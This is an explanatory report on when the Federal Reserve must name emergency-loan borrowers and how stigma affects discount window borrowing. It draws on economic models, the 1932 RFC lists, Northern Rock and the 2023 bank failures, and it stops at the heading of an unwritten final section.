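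Section 11(s) treats a facility as terminated 24 months after it stops lending, if the Board has not ended it sooner. Because borrowers' names are due one year after termination, the Board could otherwise have put off disclosure indefinitely by stopping lending but leaving the facility authorised. If the Board had done this with the Bank Term Funding Program in March 2024, the law would have ended the program in March 2026 and the names would have been due in March 2027, three years after the last loans and four years after the first.

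Until the release date, section 11(s) shields these details from FOIA requests through Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute keeps confidential.

Congress ordered the Board's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, to study how the shield affected public access to information about the Fed's lending and open market operations, and to recommend whether to keep the shield. The report was due by January 21, 2013, 30 months after the Act, and had to go to Congress and onto the Board's website. The Inspector General had little to study, because the first delayed release came less than four months before the deadline and covered only loans and transactions from the summer of 2010.

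### What Congress receives

Under Section 13(3), Congress gets information much sooner than the public does. According to the text on the Federal Reserve's website, the Board must report to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee within seven days after it authorises "any loan or other financial assistance" under the section. The report must justify the assistance and identify the recipients. It must also give the date, amount and form of the assistance, the collateral and its value, the interest and fees, any conditions on pay or dividends, and the expected cost to taxpayers. While a loan is outstanding, the Board must update the committees every 30 days on the value of the collateral, the income from the loan and the cost to taxpayers.

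If the Chair asks in writing, the committees must keep three things confidential: who took part, how much each participant borrowed, and details that identify the collateral. The Board then gives these only to the two committees' chairs or ranking members, at most four people. Ranking members come from the minority party, so the recipients can include someone with a political reason to object to favouritism. The Chair cannot use this power to withhold the justification for the lending, or its expected cost, from the committees' other members.

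The first report to Congress, due within seven days of the Board authorising a facility, rarely names borrowers. The Federal Reserve (2020) explains in its summary of the disclosure rules that these reports generally contain no transactions, because they are due before the facility starts to operate. The Board now authorises programmes open to many borrowers, not loans to single firms. The 30-day updates come later, when there are borrowers to name, but they are not required to include names. On a strict reading of the rules, a facility could open, lend and close without any required report to Congress identifying a borrower.

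The Bank Term Funding Program followed this pattern. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Term Funding Program* page lists 26 reports to Congress. The first came on March 16, 2023, four days after the Board authorised the facility, and the rest followed monthly until April 2025. The last, *Periodic Report* (2025), gives only totals: borrowers owed nothing, the programme had earned about $9.04 billion, and the Fed had lost no money on it.

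Neither section 11(s) nor section 13(3) requires such a report about ordinary discount window loans, even very large ones. According to Huther, three failed or failing banks (Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank) and their successors received more than 80 percent of the money the discount window lent between March 13 and March 31, 2023, in only 3 percent of its transactions. These were among the most important emergency loans since 2008, but the seven-day rule did not apply to them because the Fed made them through its standing facility.

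### Which borrowers the Fed named in 2020

The pandemic was the first big test of how the Fed would use its discretion. In March 2020 it authorised three facilities to support financial markets. The Primary Dealer Credit Facility revived the 2008 programme of the same name. The Commercial Paper Funding Facility bought short-term debt from companies and municipalities. The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility lent to banks so that they could buy assets from money market funds, which hold short-term debt and were facing withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2020) put the three facilities' outstanding loans at about $86 billion as of April 14 but did not name any borrowers.

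Congress then passed the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 27, 2020, which provided $454 billion to support further lending by the Fed. The law also required the Board to post its section 13(3) reports online within seven days of sending them to Congress. Posting them did not by itself reveal who had borrowed, because the updates did not have to name borrowers.

On April 23 the Federal Reserve (2020) went further than the law required by promising to publish the names, amounts and interest rates for every facility that used CARES Act money, at least every 30 days and "without redactions". These facilities bought corporate bonds, lent to states and cities, and supported loans to small and mid-sized businesses through the Main Street programme. On May 12 the Federal Reserve (2020) confirmed that it would also publish names monthly for the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility,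 which supported consumer and business credit, and the Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility, which financed banks' loans to small businesses that kept workers on the payroll.

The promise did not cover the three market facilities from March. According to Bloomberg's *Fed to Name Participants in Cares Act-Backed Loan Programs*, Chair Jerome Powell would ask Congress to keep their borrowers' names confidential, and the Fed would publish the names after the programmes closed.

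The Fed gave a reason for each choice. Powell said in May that the need for transparency was greater when the Fed used its emergency powers, particularly when Congress had appropriated taxpayers' money for the lending. For the market facilities, the Fed argued that naming borrowers in real time would stigmatise them and weaken its ability to keep essential markets working under stress. It promised to delay disclosure only as long as necessary for firms to take part without hesitation.

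Public money does not explain which facilities' borrowers the Fed chose to name. The Treasury had put $10 billion behind each of the commercial paper and money market facilities, but the Fed withheld their borrowers' names. It named the Paycheck Protection facility's borrowers every month, even though its own summary lists that facility separately from those that used CARES Act funding.

Stigma explains more of the pattern. Venable's *Fed Will Publicize Names of Facility Participants* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that most participants in the CARES Act facilities were banks passing credit on to others. A bank that borrowed to finance payroll loans had an obvious innocent reason, so its name on a list revealed little about its own health, whereas a securities dealer that borrowed from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility was raising cash for itself.

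But stigma does not explain everything. One corporate bond facility was designed to buy bonds directly from companies that needed money, and Venable warned that these companies would have to consider how publicity might reduce the value of the help. The risk of stigma therefore gave the Fed grounds to delay publishing their names too. Political pressure probably explains why it did not. Bloomberg reported that lawmakers from both parties had pressed the Fed to identify the companies receiving help, and that the public was angry that larger businesses had received relief money ahead of small ones in a separate programme.

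Marcus Stanley of Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to withholding any names. He told Bloomberg that firms that would refuse the money if people knew about it did not seem to need it. This is a fair test for a subsidy, but it works less well for emergency loans, because a dealer may need cash badly and still expect publicity to hurt it more than the loan would help. If it sells securities into a falling market instead of borrowing, it adds to the problem that the facility was meant to solve.

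Monthly reports named borrowers much earlier than the law required. The facilities with CARES Act backing expired at the end of 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve’s Response to COVID-19*, so the law would not have required the Fed to name their borrowers until about the end of 2021. A business that borrowed in June 2020 could expect to be named roughly a year and a half before then. The Fed was still publishing transactions from the Paycheck Protection facility in May 2026, according to its *2026 Reports to Congress Pursuant to Section 13(3)* (2026).

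Most of the other emergency programmes ran until March 2021, so the names of borrowers from the three market facilities were due around March 2022. On that schedule, a dealer that borrowed in the first weeks of the pandemic would have stayed unnamed for about two years, nearly as long as a bank that borrowed from the discount window.

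## Why could naming a borrower start a run?

The Fed's delays make sense only if naming a borrower is dangerous. Outsiders cannot see directly which banks are weak, but weak banks need emergency loans more often than sound ones. A loan is therefore evidence of weakness, even when the borrower is sound. Depositors who learn of the loan have a reason to withdraw their money, and a stronger one if they expect others to do the same. Economists have built several models of this reasoning and disagree about whether a central bank should try to remove the stigma of borrowing.

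### What a name tells depositors

Suppose 100 of 1,000 banks are weak, and that 80% of the weak banks and 10% of the sound ones borrow from the central bank. That makes 80 weak borrowers and 90 sound ones. A depositor who knows nothing else about a bank should put the chance that it is weak at 10%. If the bank's name appears on a list of borrowers, the chance rises to 80 in 170, or 47%. Most banks on the list are sound, but a depositor who can easily move money may withdraw it without being certain that the bank is weak.

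Sound banks can make the same calculation. Many could instead pay a private lender slightly more or sell some securities, and they will do so if being named would cost them more. Weak banks have fewer alternatives, so they keep borrowing from the central bank. If only 2% of the sound banks still borrow, the list contains 80 weak banks and 18 sound ones, and a named borrower has an 82% chance of being weak. No bank's condition has changed, but appearing on the list now does more damage, which gives the remaining 18 sound banks a reason to stop borrowing too.

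A small drop in the share of sound banks that borrow can start a run. Suppose depositors leave a listed bank once they think it is more likely to be weak than sound. They stay while 10% of sound banks borrow, but leave if that share drops below 8.9%, because the list then has fewer than 80 sound banks and the weak ones outnumber them.

In August 2007 the Fed tried to make borrowing look less like weakness by getting strong banks to borrow. Hu and Zhang (2025) recount in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* that officials told large banks on August 17 that the Fed would consider borrowing "a sign of strength". Citi, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wachovia then announced loans of $500 million each. But all four made clear that they did not need the money, so their example did little to help a bank that needed it. Thirty days later, borrowing at the discount window had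 fallen back to $207 million.

Depositors also have to consider what other depositors will do, since a run can ruin even a solvent bank. A central bank loan reduces this danger but doesn't end it. The hypothetical bank from the start of this account had 10 in cash, 90 in good loans and 90 in deposits. With a haircut of a fifth, it can borrow 72 against all its loans, which gives it 82 in cash to meet withdrawals that could reach 90. The last depositors in line would have to wait or take a loss.

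Each depositor therefore has to guess what the others will do. A public list of borrowers makes depositors more likely to expect a run, because everyone who reads it knows that others have read it too. A lender who discovers a loan privately doesn't have to race others to withdraw. Economists call this kind of run a coordination failure because the depositors would all be better off if they all left their money in the bank.

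### Which banks end up at the window

The example assumed that weak banks borrow more often. Ennis and Weinberg (2013), in *Over-the-counter loans, adverse selection, and stigma in the interbank market*, derive this from differences in what lending banks and investors can see. In their model, banks need cash immediately and own a long-term asset that is either good or worthless. Each looks for another bank to borrow from, and some do not find one. A bank that lends can inspect the borrower's asset, and nobody else learns of the loan. Later the borrowers sell their assets to investors, who often cannot tell a good asset from a worthless one but sometimes find out that the seller used the discount window.

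A private lender gives good terms only for a good asset, while the window charges every bank the same rate. Under some conditions, sound banks borrow privately if they can, and the window lends to all the weak banks and to the sound ones that found no private lender. A window loan is then a stronger sign of weakness when more sound banks can borrow privately. Suppose 1,000 banks need cash, 100 of them are weak, and 80% of the sound ones find a private lender. The window then serves 100 weak banks and 180 sound ones, so 36% of its borrowers are weak. If 95% of the sound banks find a private lender, the window serves 100 weak banks and 45 sound ones, so 69% of its borrowers are weak.

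Investors pay less for a bank's asset if they know the bank has borrowed from the Fed's discount window, so a sound bank may borrow from a private lender at a higher rate than the window charges. The private rate falls between the lender's own cost of funds and the most the borrower would pay to avoid the window. If the Fed cuts its rate, only that upper limit falls, so the private rate falls by less than the Fed's rate. The gap between the two rates widens even though investors think no worse of window borrowers. Researchers who use the gap to measure stigma could then conclude that stigma has risen when only the Fed's rate has changed.

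In Ennis and Weinberg's model, stigma rises when weak banks switch from private lenders to the discount window, even though more banks are then using it. Extra borrowing reduces stigma only if enough of the extra borrowers are sound.

Hu and Zhang use a similar idea to explain the Term Auction Facility, the Fed's crisis auctions of loans. In their model, a bank's gain from a window loan is

(1 − θ)R − r − pk

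Here θ is the bank's strength, known only to the bank, and 1 − θ is the chance that it will suddenly need cash. R is what it would lose by failing, r is the interest, p is the chance that outsiders detect the loan, and k is the damage if they do. k grows as the average strength of the window's borrowers falls. Banks borrow if the total is positive, so the weakest borrow and the strongest do not.

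A lower p means more borrowing, which is the simplest argument for secrecy. But Hu and Zhang also show that borrowing can fall when the weakest banks get weaker, even as the need for cash grows. This happens because the weakening raises k for every borrower, so banks near the borderline stop borrowing.

The auctions partly solved this by paying out the money three days after banks had bid. The weakest banks could not wait and went to the window, which left a stronger group in the auctions. Auction loans therefore carried less stigma, which attracted banks that would not have borrowed from the window. Some banks paid extra to avoid looking like a window borrower, and in 21 of the 60 auctions the winning rate was above the window's rate. In the model, total lending rises on average, but the window loses its better borrowers and its stigma gets worse.

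These results depend on outsiders knowing which facility a bank used. If they could learn only that it had borrowed from the Fed, an auction loan would carry the same stigma as a window loan, and no bank would pay extra for the auction loan. A list that names the facility therefore stigmatizes window borrowers more than a list that names only the borrowers.

### When stigma is useful

Two other models treat stigma as part of how emergency lending works. Thomas Philippon and Vasiliki Skreta published one in 2012, and Ennis (2018) works out its implications for stigma in *Interventions in markets with adverse selection*. In the model, firms stand in for banks. They have to borrow to make a worthwhile investment, and only they know how good their existing assets are. Private lenders charge them all the same rate, based on the average risk. The best firms find that rate too expensive, so they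 do not invest. The government then lends to the weakest firms. Those left in the private market are safer on average, so the market rate falls and more firms invest.

The programme works because it attracts weak borrowers, so Ennis suggests that stigma here is perhaps "a good thing". In the original model, stigma costs the borrowers nothing because the government lends them all they need and they never have to borrow from private lenders. Ennis adds a version in which the government lends only part of the money. If that part is small, the programme's borrowers pay private lenders more for the rest than firms that avoided the programme do. The second version is closer to the position of real banks, which constantly have to renew their funding. But neither version includes depositors who can withdraw, so neither shows that a public list would be safe in a panic.

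Ennis also finds that the same lending terms can instead attach stigma to private borrowing. If everyone expects firms to borrow from the government, a firm that asks for a private loan looks suspicious. What lenders infer from a loan therefore depends partly on where they expect sound firms to borrow.

*Fighting Crises with Secrecy* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2020) makes the strongest theoretical case for hiding names, and it models a different kind of run. Depositors withdraw because they find that the assets behind their deposits are bad, not because they fear that others will withdraw. Each depositor can pay to inspect those assets. In normal times, banks' assets are good enough on average that inspection is not worth the cost. A crisis begins when the average falls and depositors start to inspect.

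Suppose a depositor has 100 at stake, the bank's new investment has a 10% chance of failing, and the older asset that backs the deposit has a 30% chance of being bad. The inspection guards against a loss of 100 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3. If it costs 2, the depositor inspects. Now the central bank secretly swaps government bonds for the assets of 40% of banks. The depositor's own bank has a 60% chance of not being one of them, so the benefit of looking falls to 1.8, and the depositor does not bother. (This keeps the 30% fixed for simplicity. In the model, the banks that do not borrow are better than average, which helps further.)

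The secret loans have protected the 60% of banks that did not borrow. If the central bank published the list, depositors would know which banks still held doubtful assets, the benefit of inspecting them would rise back to 3, and the run would resume at the banks not on the list. The central bank could still stop the run, but every bank would have to borrow, and taxpayers would bear more of the cost of defaults.

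Gorton and Ordoñez value stigma because it keeps borrowers from announcing that they now hold safe bonds. The announcement would also reveal that their own assets were poor, and in the model those assets remain poor in the next period, after the bonds have gone. Ordoñez described secrecy as "the end, not the means" of emergency lending in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Quietly preventing a bank run* (2020).

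In this model, secret lending works better than public lending only if the central bank sets the haircut about right. If the haircut is too high, no bank borrows in secret, but every bank may still borrow publicly on the same terms, because a bank that didn't would certainly face a run.

### What a delay can and cannot do

In 2009, Bernanke objected to releasing names "in real-time, in the midst of the financial crisis", as the American Economic Association quotes him. A delay answers that objection if the names reveal little about the banks' current health by the time they are published. In the example of the named borrower, its chance of being weak is 47%, which is 37 points higher than an average bank's. If four-fifths of that difference has disappeared by publication, because weak banks have recovered or closed, the name implies a 17% chance. If only a fifth has disappeared, it implies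 40%, which is almost as alarming as on the first day. A fixed two-year lag therefore relies on banks recovering or failing within that time.

A delay also protects a borrower only if outsiders can't work out its name, and the weekly totals have long helped them guess. Hu and Zhang describe a British example. On August 30, 2007, the Bank of England said that it had lent almost £1.6 billion, without naming a borrower. Journalists and traders tried to identify the borrower. Barclays at first declined to confirm that it had borrowed, then blamed a technical breakdown in the clearing system. If outsiders have a 30% chance of working out the name at once, a legal delay removes at most 70% of the immediate danger.

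Even if nobody guesses that a bank has borrowed, the bank may not want its name published two years later. In *Discount Window Stigma*, Fischer (2016), then the Fed's vice chair, warned that some of Dodd-Frank's reporting requirements "may worsen the stigma problem". Fear of being named deters sound banks most, because they would save only a little by borrowing, whereas a bank that expects to fail within days will accept almost any later embarrassment. Sound banks therefore stop borrowing first, which raises the share of weak banks on the list even before it is published.

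In a laboratory game, Armantier and Holt (2020), in *Overcoming Discount Window Stigma*, found that making loans harder to detect did not overcome stigma, but having banks borrow regularly at random could. Random borrowing might help because it adds many sound banks to the list of borrowers. If the central bank also picked 30% of the 1,000 banks at random to borrow, the list would have 86 weak banks and 333 sound ones, and a named borrower would have only a 21% chance of being weak. A delay alone does not change the mix of weak and sound banks on the list.

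Stigma can also do harm long before a bank needs money. In *Anticipatory discount window stigma*, Schulhofer-Wohl (2024) distinguishes the fear that stops a bank from borrowing in an emergency from "anticipatory stigma", which arises when a bank plans on the assumption that it would never want to borrow. A prepared bank can get a discount window loan in a few minutes, but preparing means signing a legal agreement and pledging collateral, which can take several weeks for assets such as mortgages. A bank that does not expect to use the window has little reason to prepare. At the end of 2023, most banks and credit unions had pledged no collateral.

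Some of these banks may be predicting their own behaviour correctly, but others may find in a crisis that they would much rather borrow than fail. Schulhofer-Wohl gives Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as possible examples, since both tried to borrow in March 2023 without being properly prepared. He does not claim that stigma explains their lack of preparation, and the Fed's review concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. Hal Scott (2026), in *Stigma and the Discount Window*, sees the same episode as a sign that banks quickly overcome any stigma when their survival is at stake, and says that nobody has yet shown that stigma makes bank failures more likely. Both views can be right, because a bank can lose its reluctance on the last day and still be too late to pledge its collateral.

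A promise to keep names secret for two years helps with this problem only if bankers believe it when they make their plans. Schulhofer-Wohl points out that bankers may expect someone to detect the loan sooner. He discusses proposals to require banks to prepare, or to make it easier for them to do so, which could help even if the stigma remained.

### The case for naming borrowers at once

When a bank takes too much risk, large depositors and lenders can restrain it by charging it more or withdrawing their money. Economists call this market discipline. It depends on information, and a central bank that hides its borrowers withholds some of the most useful information. Ordoñez accepts that secrecy may encourage banks to take more risk, and that politicians may push for more discretionary use of public money if nobody will find out.

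Secrecy also misleads people who are still deciding where to put their money. Suppose the hypothetical bank's loans are worth 70, not 90, so with its 10 in cash it has 80 in assets and owes depositors 90. The central bank misjudges the bank's health and lends it 50 against loans worth 62.5. Depositors owed 60 withdraw all their money. The bank now has 70 in loans and owes the central bank 50, which leaves 20 for the remaining depositors, who are owed 30 and so lose a third of their money. Anyone who bought the bank's shares while the lending was secret loses everything. If the authorities had closed the bank at the start and shared the loss equally among depositors, each would have lost 11%.

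Naming a borrower could realistically start a run. According to Ennis, failing banks have often used discount window loans to pay off uninsured depositors, which affects how much the deposit insurance fund loses. Publishing the name of such a bank would have warned the depositors who still had money there.

Third, secrecy harms banks that did not borrow. In the first example, 830 of the 1,000 banks did not borrow, and only 20 of those are weak. Publishing the borrowers' names would lower the estimated chance that any one of the 830 is weak from 10% to 2.4%. If the central bank instead reveals only that it has lent a large sum, it protects the 170 borrowers' privacy but leaves every bank under suspicion, including the 810 sound banks that did not borrow.

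Gorton and Ordoñez's answer to that last objection depends on how bad the crisis is. They assume that depositors would inspect even the best bank if they knew it held no government bonds, so a bank's absence from the list would not reassure them. If it did, weak banks would also have a reason to stay off the list, and depositors could no longer use it to tell weak banks from sound ones. The figure of 2.4% holds only while most weak banks keep borrowing. In a milder crisis they might keep borrowing, and publication could then do sound banks more good than harm.

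On market discipline, Ordoñez replies that governments should curb the bad incentives directly instead of introducing "inefficient transparency". Publicity also punishes sound banks, since the list in the first example exposes 90 of them along with 80 weak ones. A delayed list keeps some discipline, because managers know their banks will eventually be named. But it also keeps some stigma, because if publication in two years is unpleasant enough to restrain a reckless banker, it will also discourage a careful one from borrowing.

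Secrecy is hardest to defend when it misleads investors. A run might have cost depositors as a group more than the secret loan did, but the losses in the example fall on particular people who stayed or bought shares because they did not know about the loan, and publishing a list two years later does not repay them. A central bank can protect them only by not lending to insolvent banks, and in a crisis it often cannot be sure which banks are insolvent.

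## What happened to banks whose borrowing became public at once?

The best evidence comes from 1932, when American newspapers began printing the names of banks that had secretly borrowed from a government lender. The listed banks lost deposits, and far fewer banks applied for a first loan afterward, but publication seems to have caused few failures. Northern Rock's run in 2007 and two American cases from 2023 are harder to interpret because those banks were already losing funding when the public learned of their borrowing.

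### How the names came out in 1932

Anbil and Vossmeyer explain in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (2017) that at the end of 1931 the Fed could lend only to its member banks, which made up 39 percent of US banks. President Herbert Hoover therefore created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government agency that opened on February 2, 1932 and could lend to both members and non-members. It charged one to two percentage points more than the Fed's discount window, but it lent for up to three years and accepted worse collateral. Both lenders kept borrowers' names secret, and the RFC sent messages to its local offices in code.

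On July 21, 1932, Congress ordered the RFC to send it monthly reports naming new borrowers. Hoover considered a veto, but the Senate majority leader assured him that nobody would release the names without Congress's approval. The clerks of the House and Senate were supposed to hold the reports until Congress returned in December. Instead, South Trimble, the House clerk, released the first one on August 22, and the New York Times printed it. More lists followed until January 26, 1933. Congressional leaders now get early access to the names of emergency borrowers through the same kind of confidential report.

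The first list makes a good natural experiment because the date of a loan decided whether a bank appeared on it. The list covered loans that the RFC authorised between July 21 and July 31, so it left out a bank whose loan was authorised on July 20 but included a similar bank whose loan was authorised a day later. Trimble published every name he had, so he did not single out weak banks. The later lists are a less clean test because they covered loans up to the end of December, when banks already knew that borrowing might expose them. For the months before July 21, those lists named only banks with loans of more than $100,000.

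### What depositors did

Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. Both groups had borrowed, so the difference is more likely to reflect publicity than the weakness that led them to borrow. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, cites a 2015 draft of Anbil's study, which reported the effect as a 5 to 7 percent loss in the ratio of deposits to assets.

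That ratio can understate withdrawals, because paying out deposits also reduces a bank's assets. Suppose a bank with 100 in assets and 65 in deposits pays out 10. Its ratio drops from 65 to 61 percent, a fall of 6 percent, although depositors have taken out 15 percent of their money. By either measure, deposits at the average listed bank fell seriously but did not collapse.

The stigma also seems to have faded for the banks named first once later lists named others, according to an earlier version of Anbil's study, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017). Vossmeyer suggests a likely reason. In August 1932 the public did not know how many banks were receiving RFC loans, so the first names looked exceptional. The abstract of the 2018 article omits the finding that stigma faded, so that finding deserves less weight than the main result.

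Another kind of stigma lasted much longer. In March 1933 the government closed all the country's banks for several days and then let them reopen at different times. In *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023) found that the stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade, even for banks that were as strong as those that had reopened sooner. This may be because a late reopening looked like an official verdict on a bank's health, whereas an RFC loan could have an innocent explanation.

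### How many banks failed because of the lists

Atlee Pomerene, the RFC's chairman, called the publication "the most damnable and vicious thing that was ever done", and several historians have blamed it for the banking panic of early 1933. Butkiewicz, in *The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the gold standard, and the banking panic*, tested this by checking whether more banks closed in states where the lists named a larger share of them. Publication increased failures, but the increase was small relative to the number of banks named, and Butkiewicz concludes that publication did not set off the final panic. Keehn and Smiley had earlier matched the lists against closures and found 264 closures between March 1932 and March 1933 in which publication might have played a part. The FDIC counts 1,453 suspensions in 1932 alone, and some of the 264 banks would surely have closed anyway.

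Vossmeyer's estimate is lower still. In a sample of five states, publication raised a listed bank's chance of failure by 0.48 percentage points, or about one extra failure for every 200 banks listed. Mason, who studied Federal Reserve member banks, found that publication had positive effects.

The number may be low partly because listed banks could borrow more from the RFC. In the Fed's Atlanta district, Anbil and Vossmeyer found that listed banks were 52 percentage points more likely than other borrowers to use the RFC after August 22. Part of this difference is circular, since borrowing in September put a bank on a later list. But listed banks also had less secrecy to protect, and they needed cash to pay departing depositors.

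Compared with those of banks that borrowed only from the Fed, the listed banks' loans fell by 15.3 percentage points as a share of the previous period's assets, and their bonds and other securities fell by 9.8 points. Anbil and Vossmeyer count a failed bank's holdings as zero, so these averages reflect both closures and shrinkage at surviving banks. Vossmeyer found a milder effect on lending. Each $10,000 that a bank borrowed from the RFC led to about $5,740 more in loans on its books in January 1935, and publication reduced that increase by $319.

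### What other banks did

The lists had a larger effect on banks that had not yet borrowed. Vossmeyer counted daily applications to the RFC in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. Before the first list, an average of 3.45 banks a day applied for the first time. From then until federal deposit insurance began in 1934, the average was 0.60, a drop of 83 percent. Repeat applications and renewals rose over the same period, so the total hardly fell. The RFC rejected about the same share of applications as before, so fear of rejection probably does not explain the drop in first-time applications.

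The raw drop probably overstates the effect, because any new lender runs out of first-time applicants. Nearly 700 of the roughly 1,800 banks in these states had already applied by August 22, and they were presumably the neediest. Still, about 60 percent had not applied, so a shrinking pool alone can't explain an 83 percent drop.

The timing also suggests that bankers reacted more to seeing the lists of names in the newspaper than to the law that created the risk of being named. Vossmeyer's statistical model, which allows for the number of applications on the previous day, shows no clear drop after July 21, when Congress ordered the reports. After August 22, the expected number of new applicants fell at once by about 46 percent.

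To estimate the effects of this reluctance, Vossmeyer picked out 218 banks that had never applied but whose finances resembled those of successful applicants. Vossmeyer estimated that RFC loans would have lowered their chance of failure by 1.6 percentage points, saving three or four of the 37 that failed, and that the banks would have lent about $6,640 more for each $10,000 they borrowed. These figures are less certain than the count of applications, because nobody knows why the 218 banks didn't apply. The published article, *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Credit Provision* (Vossmeyer 2019), also concludes that stigma slowed the production of credit.

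Some banks could still borrow secretly from the Fed. In *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer studied national banks in the Atlanta district, which could all use both the RFC and the Fed's discount window. Before the first list of RFC borrowers was published, 55 percent of the banks that borrowed used only the Fed. Afterwards, excluding the listed banks, 88 of the 132 borrowers (67 percent) used only the Fed, and the other 44 still used the RFC.

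At the end of 1931, these 88 banks and the 44 looked much alike, with capital worth 13 percent of assets and similar amounts of safe government bonds. Two years later, the banks that stayed with the RFC held 12.1 percentage points less in government bonds, relative to deposits, than those that used only the Fed, and the listed banks held 20.6 points less. The gap fits the theory that publicity drives away sound borrowers first. It may also reflect collateral, since the RFC accepted bonds and mortgages that the Fed would have refused, and a bank with nothing better to pledge could not switch.

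Anbil and Vossmeyer see one benefit in this. If only weak banks use a lender that might expose them, examiners learn which banks to watch. But in a panic, that benefit does not justify deterring sound banks, because the lender wants to get cash to as many of them as possible. Most US banks were worse off than those in the study because they did not belong to the Federal Reserve and could not borrow from the discount window.

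### Northern Rock, September 2007

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, raised about a quarter of its money from savers and most of the rest from investors and other banks. The markets where it borrowed froze on August 9, 2007, and within days the bank warned its regulator that it was heading for trouble. On the evening of Thursday, September 13, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The authorities confirmed the support the next morning and said that the bank was solvent. Savers queued outside its branches anyway and withdrew about £1 billion that day. The queues continued until Monday, September 17, when the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, promised that the government would guarantee the bank's deposits.

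The leak probably contributed little to this run. It came only hours before the official announcement, so savers would have heard the same news on Friday morning without it. At most, it prevented the authorities from presenting the loan as reassurance before others presented it as an emergency.

News of the support, from whatever source, is a much more likely cause. Most savers had left their money in the bank through a month of funding trouble and began to queue as soon as they heard about the rescue. They had good reason to, because British deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000, so a saver with £35,000 could lose £3,300.

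Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, told members of Parliament that he would have preferred to lend to Northern Rock covertly but believed that European market rules prevented it. Secrecy might have avoided the queues, but it would not have brought back the investors who had stopped lending in August, which was why Northern Rock needed help. Its savers' deposits fell from about £24 billion in June to about £10 billion in December, and most of the withdrawals came after the guarantee. The Bank of England's loans eventually passed £25 billion, which would have been hard to hide, and the government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

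### Two banks that announced their own borrowing

In March 2023 some American banks disclosed their Fed loans themselves. First Republic, a Californian bank with many wealthy customers, came under pressure as soon as Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10. It lost 60 percent of its business deposits in three business days, according to PCBB (2026), a newsletter for community banks that summarises an FDIC study. It borrowed as much as $109 billion from the Fed's discount window and told investors about the borrowing. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it as a show of confidence.

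*Learning from banks’ 2023 borrowing from the Fed* (Huther and Gohel, 2025) uses the Fed's loan records to trace what followed. First Republic borrowed overnight until the end of March, when it switched to a 90-day loan. On April 21 it repaid that loan early and took out another, due in mid-May. Investors reacted badly to its quarterly results on April 24, and it began to borrow overnight again on top of the longer loan. The authorities closed it on May 1, when it owed the Fed $79 billion. The Fed got all its money back, but the failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $13 billion.

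Western Alliance, a Phoenix bank that competed with Silicon Valley Bank for technology clients, survived. Bank Director's *Who’s Afraid of the Discount Window?* (2024) puts its borrowing from the Fed at $25 billion by March 12, 2023, based on the bank's statements. Its deposits fell by about 11 percent but ended the year higher than they started.

First Republic borrowed in response to a run that had already begun, so its failure does not prove that disclosing the borrowing was fatal. Investors already knew about the Fed loan when the bank reported its results on April 24. They then learned something worse, that deposits had fallen by more than $70 billion in the quarter, even counting the $30 billion from the large banks. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank suffered enormous runs without announcing any Fed loan. Signature lost 49 percent of its business deposits in three business days,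 according to PCBB. First Republic's announcement may still have made some customers leave sooner, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the bank had kept quiet.

Western Alliance's survival does not prove that openness is safe either. On March 12 the government promised to protect every depositor at the two failed banks, and the Fed opened its new emergency programme. Both steps would have calmed Western Alliance's customers whatever the bank had said about its borrowing. Banks also choose whether to announce that they have borrowed, and a bank that expects its customers to take the news well is more likely to do so. Still, Western Alliance disclosed its borrowing and most of its depositors stayed, which counts against the strongest version of the stigma argument. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, made that argument in 2024 when he said that a bank that borrows for real,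 and not as a test, has "effectively" told the world it failed.

By disclosing its borrowing, First Republic may have helped other banks. Huther and Gohel show that First Republic took most of the record discount window lending in March 2023, and that borrowing by all other banks returned to its historical average within three weeks. Investors who knew about First Republic's loans had less reason to suspect other banks.

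### How far 1932 applies today

The most obvious difference is deposit insurance, which the United States did not have nationally until 1934. Evidence from New York suggests that it matters. After the bank closures of March 1933, the state's regulator stopped publishing the balance sheets of the banks it supervised, while the federal regulator soon resumed publication for national banks. Anderson and Copeland (2020), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that the state banks had about 4 percent more in deposits than the national banks that year. The gap disappeared in 1934, after insurance began. Neighbouring New Jersey had no such gap in either year, so general differences between state and national banks do not explain the one in New York.

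This study concerns balance sheets, not borrowers' names, but the same reasoning applies to names. Fully insured depositors have little reason to care about either, but modern banks are still at risk because about 40 percent of US deposits were uninsured in 2019. Businesses and wealthy customers hold much of that money, and they can move it far faster than savers could withdraw cash in 1932. Naming a borrower today would probably frighten a smaller share of depositors than in 1932, but those depositors could empty their accounts within days.

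The 1932 lists were also a surprise at first. The banks on the August list had borrowed under a promise of secrecy, so they included sound banks that would not have borrowed had they expected to be named. A rule of prompt publication would deter those banks, so Anbil's results may understate how depositors would react to the banks that still borrowed. The results may instead overstate the reaction, because a leak can alarm depositors by suggesting that officials have lost control, and depositors may get used to lists published on schedule.

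After August 22, any bank that applied to the RFC that autumn had to expect its name in the newspapers within weeks, much as it would under a rule of monthly publication. The drop in first-time applications is therefore the better guide to how banks respond when they expect prompt disclosure. However, it comes from the worst banking crisis in American history. Carlson and Rose expect depositors, especially uninsured ones, to react more strongly to bad signals in times of stress, so bankers in a calmer year might have had less to fear.

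## Does a two-year delay remove the stigma?

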